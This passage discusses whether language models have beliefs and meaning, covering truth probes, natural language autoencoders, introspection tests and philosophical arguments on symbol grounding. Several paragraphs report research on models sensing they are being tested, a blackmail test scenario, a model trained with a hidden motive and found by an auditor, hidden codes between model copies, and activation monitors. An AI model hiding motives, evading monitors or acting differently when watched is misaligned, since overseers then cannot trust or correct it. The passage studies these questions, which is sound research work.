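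Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested classifiers of this kind on negated sentences, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Classifiers trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" failed to generalise to sentences like "Paris is not in Italy". They may have learned that "Paris" and "France" go together, rather than whether a sentence is true. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes this as a general weakness of probes. A model might have one direction for cats as pets and another for cats in biology, and a probe built from examples of one could miss the other.

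*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. It describes a model's activation for a sentence roughly as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ marks truth in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains a "not". A classifier that has seen only affirmative sentences will learn the sum $t_G + t_P$. In negated sentences, however, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$. Multiplying the two gives

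$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative, and the classifier tends to label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. A classifier that uses both directions was right 94% of the time.

There is also evidence that models use such directions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activations along a truth direction and made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. But such a direction may track something other than truth. For example, many texts repeat the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice. If a direction marked this claim as true, the model might believe it, or the direction might only track what people tend to write.

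### What a belief would require

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as something like a belief:

1. Accuracy: the states generally match the facts, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know them.
2. Coherence: they fit together logically, so the model doesn't mark both a claim and its negation as true.
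3. Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on these states when it produces its output.

The first classifiers did moderately well on accuracy but poorly on uniformity, because they no longer separated true statements from false ones when the statements contained "not". Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence of use. Coherence is harder to test, because a classifier's mistakes can make a coherent model look incoherent.

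These conditions are rightly stricter than Harding's criteria for representation. A model continuing a story could represent that the bridge is blue, but that state would not match the facts or guide the model's output when someone asks about the real bridge. But the accuracy condition can't require every belief to be true. Chalmers points out that people also give many wrong answers, and that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may have a false belief. He thinks a model whose answer changes with the prompt may be making different judgments at different times.

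### Are bananas yellow, and is it true that they are?

Coherence is difficult if separate parts of a model handle the same fact. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* reports the same finding differently, with the model using different mechanisms for the correct statement that bananas are yellow and the incorrect one that they are red. Both accounts are second-hand and refer to MIT Technology Review, so the details deserve some caution.

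The Decoder's version bears on the difference between using a sentence and mentioning it. "Bananas are yellow" is about fruit, while "'Bananas are yellow' is true" is about a sentence. People move easily from one to the other, because the sentence is true exactly if bananas are yellow. A model that handled the two with unconnected mechanisms could answer "yellow" when asked what colour bananas are and still reject the sentence "Bananas are yellow".

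This is a problem for truth directions, which researchers find by comparing a model's activations on true and false sentences. These directions may therefore reflect the mechanism that classifies sentences as true or false, rather than the one that produces the model's answers about bananas.

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. But having two mechanisms for the same fact isn't enough to make a model like a book. People seem to have more than one too, since they often recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test when they couldn't have recalled it. It matters more whether changing one mechanism affects the other. Researchers could edit a model to answer that bananas are blue, then ask it whether the sentence "Bananas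 are yellow" is true. If it still answered yes, it would be hard to say which colour it believes bananas to be.

### Turning activations into sentences

Newer tools use a second language model to describe activations in English. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. Researchers must already know the answers in these examples, for instance because they put the relevant information in the prompt.

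Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

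$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text allows a closer reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions account for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

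The two copies might still develop a private code, carrying information in word choice or the order of the points. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

They also edited the texts and used the results to change the model's behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, they reused the "grab it" couplet from the earlier test of planned rhymes. The verbaliser's text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, the carrots with cheese and "habit" with "house", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line followed the edit, most commonly ending in "mouse" or "house". The edit might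 only have made those words more likely. Another experiment is more informative because neither of the words swapped in it names a number, though the model's answer was a number. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and made the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

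### Invented details and missed thoughts

The texts also contain plainly false claims. One about the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, about a passage on Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more often right than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference isn't reliable enough to judge single claims.

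Tools that answer questions have similar faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of these tools and found that rewording a question changed the tools' scores by up to ten percentage points. One tool gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

Readers can check what the verbaliser says about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no such record for what it says about the model's beliefs, such as that the model is taking part in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the verbaliser's texts showed signs of this belief on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs also became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, as we would expect if the texts reflect the model's suspicion. But in a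 test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the signs appeared less often than open statements of suspicion in the model's own output. Even the texts for tokens right beside such a statement did not mention the suspicion. So if these texts don't mention a thought, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

The tool can still help investigators. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive, then asked an AI auditor with no access to the training data to find the motive. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

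Anthropic now gives this kind of work priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms and towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers rather than producing sentences.

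### Asking the model about an injected concept

A model might also describe its own activations without a second model to translate them. Testing this requires knowing what the activations contain, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a known concept to them. He recorded the activation pattern for the concept, added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, it almost never reported one.

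In some of the successful reports, the model said it noticed something before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own output. But two simpler processes could together produce such a report. One responds to unusual activations, and the other makes the word for the injected concept more likely.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing an attitude. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer seems to depend partly on its earlier states, but the made-up reason suggests that such reports may be unreliable.

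### A readout or one more translation?

Fodor objected that translating a sentence into a machine's language doesn't explain what the sentence is about. The verbaliser translates in the other direction, from a model's internal state into a language its readers understand. If the translation is correct, we learn what the state is about, as we would from a good English translation of a Hungarian sentence. But a translation can be correct only if the original means something, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the state does.

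Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't represent its age. Someone could still train one network to describe ring patterns in English and another to reconstruct the patterns from the descriptions. From a description such as "about eighty years old, with a long drought near the middle", the second network could draw a fairly accurate set of rings, so accurate reconstruction isn't enough to show representation. The experiment with rewards and penalties provides evidence that the tree example lacks, because changing the model's state altered its behaviour in a way that fitted the edited description.

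Even so, the verbaliser might be constructing claims from separate concepts. It is a language model trained to write summaries, so it could write a full sentence about a state that contains only "rabbit" and "rhyme". One could test this with pairs such as "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor". If the verbaliser correctly reported who sees whom, and if swapping the roles in its text reversed the model's answer to that question, the state would contain more than a list of concepts.

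It can be just as unclear whether a model believes a claim as which claim it represents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts had suggested much earlier that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. If the state represented the user as Russian, and the user wasn't, the model had a false representation that no experimenter had induced. But training on these examples rewarded only a reply in the right language, so the state might have been only a plan to reply in Russian, which the verbaliser described as a belief about the user. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell the model to answer in English and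 ask it which public holidays the user probably celebrates.

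## Can relations among symbols be enough for meaning?

A state that represents a model's user as Russian should lead to other states about Russia. According to conceptual role semantics, a state gets its meaning from the pattern of other states it follows from and leads to, so these links determine what the state means as well as being evidence of it. This theory would suit language models well, since researchers can trace links between their internal states. But three well-known thought experiments have persuaded many people that relations among symbols are never enough for meaning.

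### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses programs from the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers "no", although the story doesn't say. Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside hand in questions in Chinese, and he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers.

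Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, states the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal. They manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Manipulating symbols formally neither amounts to having contents nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Many people reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This answer is weak because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man can contain a kidney that weighs 150 grams without weighing 150 grams himself, and in the same way the system inside him might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Others suggest putting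 the room inside a robot with a camera. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replies that the camera would only supply him with more symbols.

Searle's argument assumes only that formal rules govern what happens inside the system. He extends it to neural networks by replacing the room with a gym full of men who speak no Chinese, each doing the work of one part of the network. Discoveries about features, pointers or circuits therefore could not weaken the argument, since they would all count as more symbol shuffling.

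The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Searle considers a logical truth. He supports it by imagining that the man gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The network that adds on a circle is a small real example, since it has 112 possible readings. But these cases show only that a program doesn't determine its own interpretation, and a network trained on particular texts has a history as well as a program. Searle also denies having proved that a computer can't think.

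### The dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. We might look up the symbol for "zebra" and find the symbols for "horse" and "stripes", look those up, and find more symbols. Someone who already speaks English might eventually decipher the symbols, as people have done with ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language would never get from the symbols to what they mean. Harnad adds that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help this learner.

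In his solution, only some words need their own link to the world. If someone has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes, defining "zebra" as a striped horse can ground the new word, and the person could identify a zebra at first sight. The argument therefore has two premises: a definition passes on meaning only if some of its terms already have meaning from another source, and a pure symbol system has no such source.

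Harnad's argument depends on more assumptions about the system's internal workings than Searle's does. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on the tokens' shapes, where people can interpret the whole system consistently. He thought neural networks didn't meet this definition because their states don't combine systematically, and concluded that a network avoids the grounding problem as long as it "does not aspire to be a symbol system".

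Language models have features of both symbol systems and the networks Harnad contrasted with them. The numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary, but the vectors inside a model aren't, since similar words tend to have similar vectors. Models also bind names to attributes and reuse the same labels across tasks, which is closer to symbol manipulation than Harnad expected of networks. Falling outside his definition of a symbol system wouldn't be enough to ground a model. The networks he had in mind learned to connect names with sensory input, which a model trained only on text doesn't have.

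Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that philosophers who try to specify what grounding is produce only more descriptions, not grounding itself. That is true, but a theory of grounding doesn't have to produce grounding, just as a theory of digestion doesn't have to digest food. The theory has to say which relation connects symbols to things, and a system must stand in that relation for its symbols to be grounded.

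### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similar messages. But when A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

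Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which pairs each expression $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ that it can evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Intents concern things outside language. Their argument is that a system that sees only the expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them, however many expressions it sees.

The octopus argument in "Climbing towards NLU" is presented as an argument about training data, so it seems to need no premise about how the system works inside. But the paper uses such a premise when it argues that the octopus couldn't keep up the conversation without learning meaning. People always have new things to say, it argues, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. The addition network is a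 counterexample, because it answers new sums although its tokens have no fixed interpretation.

GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered A's plea for help with the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give usable advice. This refutes the prediction that such a system would fail, but not the claim that it lacks meaning, because Bender and Koller define meaning by its link to something outside language. They also limit their claim to systems that learn only to predict text, and allow that a learner could pick up some of the meaning of Java code from tests that list inputs with the correct outputs. The model that learned to write robot programs had similar help from the grids in its training text.

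### Meaning as a role

Conceptual role semantics denies Searle's third premise, or at least part of it. Procedural semantics was an early version. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines a symbol's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and decisions, including how it combines with other symbols to connect what the senses take in with what the body does. Suppose a system contains the inner sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if ... then" if the system tends to behave as follows:

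- Given "Felix is a cat", it produces "Felix is an animal".
- Given "Felix is not an animal", it produces "Felix is not a cat".
- When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it searches for "Felix is a cat".

A word's conceptual role includes only some of its causes and effects. For an English word, it excludes the ink's effect on the paper. Block compares this to the role of herring in cooking, which excludes whether herring amuse penguins.

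*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies the theory to language models, using postage stamps as one example. A country could issue stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house or stamps that exist only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things a word refers to don't determine the concept. The concept depends instead on the stamp's role as payment for delivering a letter. A model that connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right way has part of that meaning. It can learn these connections from text because people with those concepts wrote the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

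*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) reports that William Rapaport made this claim about language-processing programs in general in 2002, before large language models existed. Rapaport has also presented syntax and this kind of meaning as two ends of a continuum, which would blur the distinction that Searle's third premise relies on.

If the theory is right, a model's internal mechanism is the decisive evidence about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill point out that one can't infer what a model's internal states mean from its architecture, training data or training goal, because none of these determines how the states relate to each other. Good answers aren't enough either, since Blockhead could discuss stamps for an hour without having a state for stamps that interacts with a state for payment. The experiment that swapped Texas for California inside a model traced a step in the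 computation and, on this theory, also revealed part of what the state for Texas means.

The theory also makes meaning a matter of degree. Edits to one fact often left related facts unchanged, so the edited states had fewer links than a person's concepts have. Piantadosi and Hill accept that models only partly match human concepts. But much of their evidence is good performance and similarity between vectors, and neither is enough by their own standard. Two vectors can be close together without anything in the network using their closeness. The experiments that swap states inside a model are better evidence for their view than most of what they cite.

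### Tigers, twins and Napoleon

If links to other states determine meaning, we need to know which links count. Block gives the example of two people, one who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and one who doesn't. If every link counts, they mean different things by "tiger", and hardly any two people ever share a meaning. Philosophers call this problem holism. It also arises for the model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit changed the links of the model's state for the tower, so it would also have changed what that state means. We could then no longer say that the edit gave the model a false claim about the same tower.

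Counting only the links that define a word doesn't help much. If "is an animal" is part of the definition of "cat" and "can probably purr" isn't, then "cat" and "dog" have the same definition. Block proposes that we speak of degrees of similarity between meanings instead of calling them the same or different, much as decision theorists replaced plain belief with degrees of belief. He admits that he has no exact measure of this similarity. With a language model, one could at least count how many of a state's links remain after an edit, but someone would still have to decide how much each link matters.

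A second objection comes from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. In Block's version, a man whose trousers are on fire thinks "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jumps into a swimming pool. His double on Twin Earth thinks the same words and jumps too. Everything in their heads matches, but the man is thinking about H₂O and his double about XYZ.

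We can build the same case with language models. Suppose engineers on both planets train a network with the same starting weights on the same text, character for character. The two networks will be identical, so no circuit diagram could reveal a difference between them. But if their states are about anything in the world, one network's state for "water" should be about H₂O and the other's about XYZ, because those are the liquids that the two sets of writers drank and swam in.

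Fodor denies that role is content, for the same reason that he rejected procedural semantics. In an example that Block retells, if "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a library book, it wouldn't be about Napoleon. Fodor also accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", which is to remove meaning's relation to the world and assume that what remains is still meaning, as if removing colour from redness would leave colourless redness.

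### Adding a second factor

Block answers Putnam and Fodor by dividing meaning into two factors. One is conceptual role, which is inside the head. The other is whatever connects a symbol to the things it refers to, and Block leaves open how that works. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he leaps aside. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but has forgotten that he is Ned Block, he may stay where he is. Both thoughts attribute the same danger to the same man, so conceptual role explains the leap and reference can't. We still need reference to explain whether either thought is true, because that depends on who is in danger.

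The role also helps to settle the reference. It works like a function that takes in a thinker's surroundings and gives back a referent:

$$\text{role}_{\text{water}}(\text{Earth}) = \mathrm{H_2O}, \qquad \text{role}_{\text{water}}(\text{Twin Earth}) = \mathrm{XYZ}$$

The word "today" works the same way, with the date in place of the planet.

This is a good answer, but it concedes a lot to the sceptic about language models. Block is willing to call role just an aspect of meaning, or one of the things that determine it. The thought that water is wet can't be correct or mistaken until something settles what "water" refers to, and roles alone can't settle that. So a network with exactly the right roles would still lack a factor in meaning.

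Gilbert Harman tried to explain meaning with one factor, a symbol's role, by counting its relations to things outside the person as part of that role. The role of the concept of red would then include its connection with red things. Block objects that Harman still needs everything a theory of reference normally needs. To explain how we can think about Aristotle, for instance, the role would have to include a chain of other people's talk going back centuries. Harman's theory and the two-factor theory would then differ only in whether they count these outside connections as part of the role.

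Piantadosi and Hill prefer to treat reference as optional, because many meaningful expressions, such as "aphid-sized accordion", refer to nothing. But we understand that phrase because we know what aphids and accordions are, just as someone can understand "zebra" by knowing what horses and stripes are. The example shows that some expressions can have meaning without referring to anything, but it doesn't show that all of them could at once.

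### One structure, many subjects

A map seems to offer a way out. Its parts stand in relations that match the relations between places, so perhaps a network's states are about whatever they resemble in this way. More exactly, a structural correspondence is an assignment $f$ of things in the world to internal states, such that whenever a relation $R$ holds between two states, a matching relation $S$ holds between the two things:

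$$R(a,b) \;\Leftrightarrow\; S(f(a), f(b))$$

The relations don't have to be the same kind, so closeness between vectors could match closeness between cities or between colours. Artiga (2026) describes the view that using such a correspondence makes a mechanism a clear case of representation rather than a mere detector.

The trouble is that one structure fits many subjects. Suppose a network has three states at positions 0, 1 and 3 along some direction in its activations:

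| State | Position | Railway station (km from the coast) | Film (year of release) | Soup (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 1950 | 20 |
| *b* | 1 | 100 | 1960 | 30 |
| *c* | 3 | 300 | 1980 | 50 |

In every column, the second gap is twice the first, so the states match the stations, the films and the soups equally well. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection in 1928. If any relation can count as $S$, we can assign the three states to a spoon, a cloud and the number nine, and define a relation that holds among them in the right pattern. Someone who claims only that some relation matches is then claiming little more than that there are three things.

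Søgaard replies that in a language model the relation between vectors is a fixed measure of distance, and that only recognisable relations in the world should count. This rules out the spoon and the cloud, but not the stations, films and soups. Comparing more items helps more. The studies that looked for maps in Llama-2 used tens of thousands of places, and with that many it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the soups fitted too. The statistics of text are a rival that does fit, because people write about the world and this gives the statistics a similar structure to it.

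### Sydney or Canberra?

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025, since published in *Mind & Language*) takes this rival explanation as its central problem. If a model's vectors for "turquoise" and "navy" are arranged like the colours, the model might be using the vectors' likeness to the colours. Or it might be using their likeness to the ways people use colour words, with the match to the colours as a side effect. Williams argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it, and that exploiting it requires two things.

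For a relation among symbols to carry meaning, the network's processing must respond to it. The neurons in a brain may differ slightly in colour, and by chance their colours may match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain reacts to them. Language models do respond to some relations between vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other prompts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

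The match with the world must also help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

Whether a model succeeds depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it has, as in teleosemantic theories. Even a model whose only task is prediction could use a correspondence with the world to make its predictions. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors.

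Williams therefore proposes an experiment using cases where patterns in text don't match facts about the world. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the model's vectors to match either the real capitals or the patterns in text more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

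The closest experiment to this so far is by Chen and colleagues from 2023. They pushed two models' internal coordinates for cities away from the true values, and the models became clearly worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing the coordinates closer to the true values helped only a little. This suggests that the models use the coordinates, but Williams points out that the study didn't test the rival structure in the text. The study also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict words. Williams concludes that content about the world is a real possibility for models that learn only from text, but not an established fact.

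### Søgaard's map of the debate

Søgaard sorts people's positions by whether they think language models have inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which connects text to the world. They also disagree about where reference comes from. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, for example, thinks chatbots are the only language models that have it, because they learn from people's feedback.

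| Who holds it | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No |
| Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No |
| Søgaard, in earlier work | Yes | Yes, from structure inside the model |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes, from links to the people who use the words |
| Butlin | Yes | Only in chatbots |
| Søgaard, now | Yes | Yes, from both structure and outside links |

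Søgaard thinks the first two rows are closer than they look, since it would be odd to deny that models can draw inferences from text. But Searle can accept that models draw the right inferences and still deny that their symbols mean anything. Søgaard's standard for inferential semantics is also easy to meet. A model needs a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations between them, and he allows that a database such as WikiData can be such a network. WikiData's entries have only derived content, so meeting this standard doesn't show that a model's states have content of their own.

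Models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can match words across languages without a dictionary. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words, and concludes that they have at least a weak form of reference, to other representations of the world if not to the world itself. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence of shared conceptual roles, with no need for reference. Bender and Koller wrote that if such methods ever translated accurately, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding.

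Piantadosi and Hill's reading seems the most natural to me, because two sets of relations only need to be alike to be matched. They are probably alike because speakers of both languages talk about the same world. But a model could learn that shared structure from the texts and still have states that are only about words.

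## Are the states about the world or about text?

The texts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature are consistent with at least three interpretations of the feature. It may be about the bridge, about wording typical of texts about the bridge, or about the words likely to come next.

The three readings differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a traveller writes "a huge red suspension bridge in the fog" about the bridge in Lisbon, and the feature becomes active. The traveller may go on to mention Lisbon, or may mix up two holidays and call the bridge the Golden Gate.

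| If the feature is about ... | and the next words mention Lisbon, it is | and the next words wrongly mention the Golden Gate, it is |
|---|---|---|
| the Golden Gate Bridge | mistaken | mistaken |
| wording typical of texts about that bridge | correct | correct |
| the words that come next | mistaken | correct |

The feature's activity is the same in every cell, so we can't find the right row by measuring it.

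### Flies or little dark things?

Philosophers have long argued about a simpler case, that of what certain cells in a frog's eye represent. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, the cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. The cells also fire at pellets and shadows. Firing at a pellet is a misrepresentation if the cells represent flies, but not if they represent small dark things, even though the pellet is useless to the frog.

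Dennett quotes a third option from Fodor, that the cells respond to the patterns of light that "little ambient black things" cast on the eye. This corresponds to the text readings of the bridge feature. The frog's eye receives only light, much as a language model receives only tokens. So anyone who argues that a model's states must be about tokens because it receives nothing else should also accept that a frog's states are about light, unless they can identify a relevant difference between the frog and the model.

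### Information and the problem of error

On the simplest theories, a state is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the strict definition of the philosopher Fred Dretske. Given suitable background conditions, a state $r$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if

$$P(p \mid r) = 1$$

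A weaker definition requires only that the state make $p$ more likely than it was before.

Under the strict definition, a feature can never be wrong. If the feature is sometimes active for the Lisbon bridge, its activity never carried the information that a text was about the Golden Gate. It carried at most the information that the text was about one bridge or the other, which is true. We can add any other cause to the list in the same way, so no activation counts as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The weaker definition allows false alarms, but the feature's activity makes many things more likely, including fog, orange paint and a writer who has been to California, and the definition doesn't determine which of them the feature represents.

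We might select whatever the state carries the most information about. Let $W$ be the situations that people write about, $T$ all the text a model receives in training and in its prompt, and $S$ the model's state. Since $W$ affects $S$ only through $T$, a standard theorem of information theory gives

$$I(W;S) \le I(T;S)$$

If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, a language model's state would never represent the world rather than the text, because it can't carry more information about the situations than about the text describing them. Similarly, the cells in a frog's eye can't carry more information about flies than about the light reaching the eye. This rule would mean that no creature could represent anything beyond its senses, which is a good reason to reject it.

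Dretske's own solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, is that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be wrong later. This might let us treat the feature's response in the Lisbon case as an error, if the feature responded only to the Golden Gate by the end of training. It doesn't tell us whether the feature represents the bridge or text about the bridge, because the model never encountered one without the other.

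Fodor used the way causes depend on each other to determine what a state is about. On his theory, the Lisbon bridge activates the feature only because the Golden Gate does. If the Golden Gate stopped activating the feature, the Lisbon bridge would too, but not the other way round, so the feature is about the Golden Gate. But the same reasoning suggests that the feature is about text rather than the Golden Gate, because the bridge can activate it only through texts or pictures, whereas the texts would activate it even if the bridge were a hoax.

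### What was the state selected for?

Teleosemantics starts from the idea of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is their function. A failing heart still has that function. Similarly, cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, because responding to edges helped animals to act. Some drawings make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. The cells then respond to edges that don't exist, and we can call this a mistake because their function is to detect edges.

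A state can be about something in the world even if it is wrong most of the time. An animal that flees from ten harmless shadows and one real predator does better than one that ignores all eleven, so evolution can favour a predator detector that is usually wrong.

Teleosemantics seems to imply that the frog's state represents flies, since pellets never fed a frog. Fodor objected that most small dark things around frogs were flies, so the same history fits both descriptions, and "Darwin doesn't care" which one we choose. Dennett largely agrees. He thinks we can use harms and benefits to tell serious errors from normal working, provided that we ignore far-fetched readings. This doesn't establish an ultimate fact about what the frog's states represent, and he sees no need for one.

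The theory seems to support the text readings, because it points to a difference between the frog and a language model. The frog gets fed only if there is a fly behind the pattern of light. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the right token whether or not the sentence is true. If a text says that the Golden Gate Bridge is green, the training procedure favours "green". Beckmann and Queloz note a related worry that any system that predicts such data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data. A state's correlation with the bridge could therefore be a by-product of success at predicting text.

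### Five kinds of grounding

The fullest answer to this objection comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, asking how vectors can have meaning of their own when the network only does arithmetic with them. They begin by separating five relations that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
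|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word and a representation from the senses or of movement | "dog" and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | the ways two speakers interpret a word | both take "dog" to mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | a word and stored information | "dog" and a database entry about dogs |

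They argue that only the referential kind solves the problem. A mental image of a dog is itself a representation, so something must make it an image of a dog. Database entries and the interpretations that two speakers share need the same explanation. The exceptions are words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

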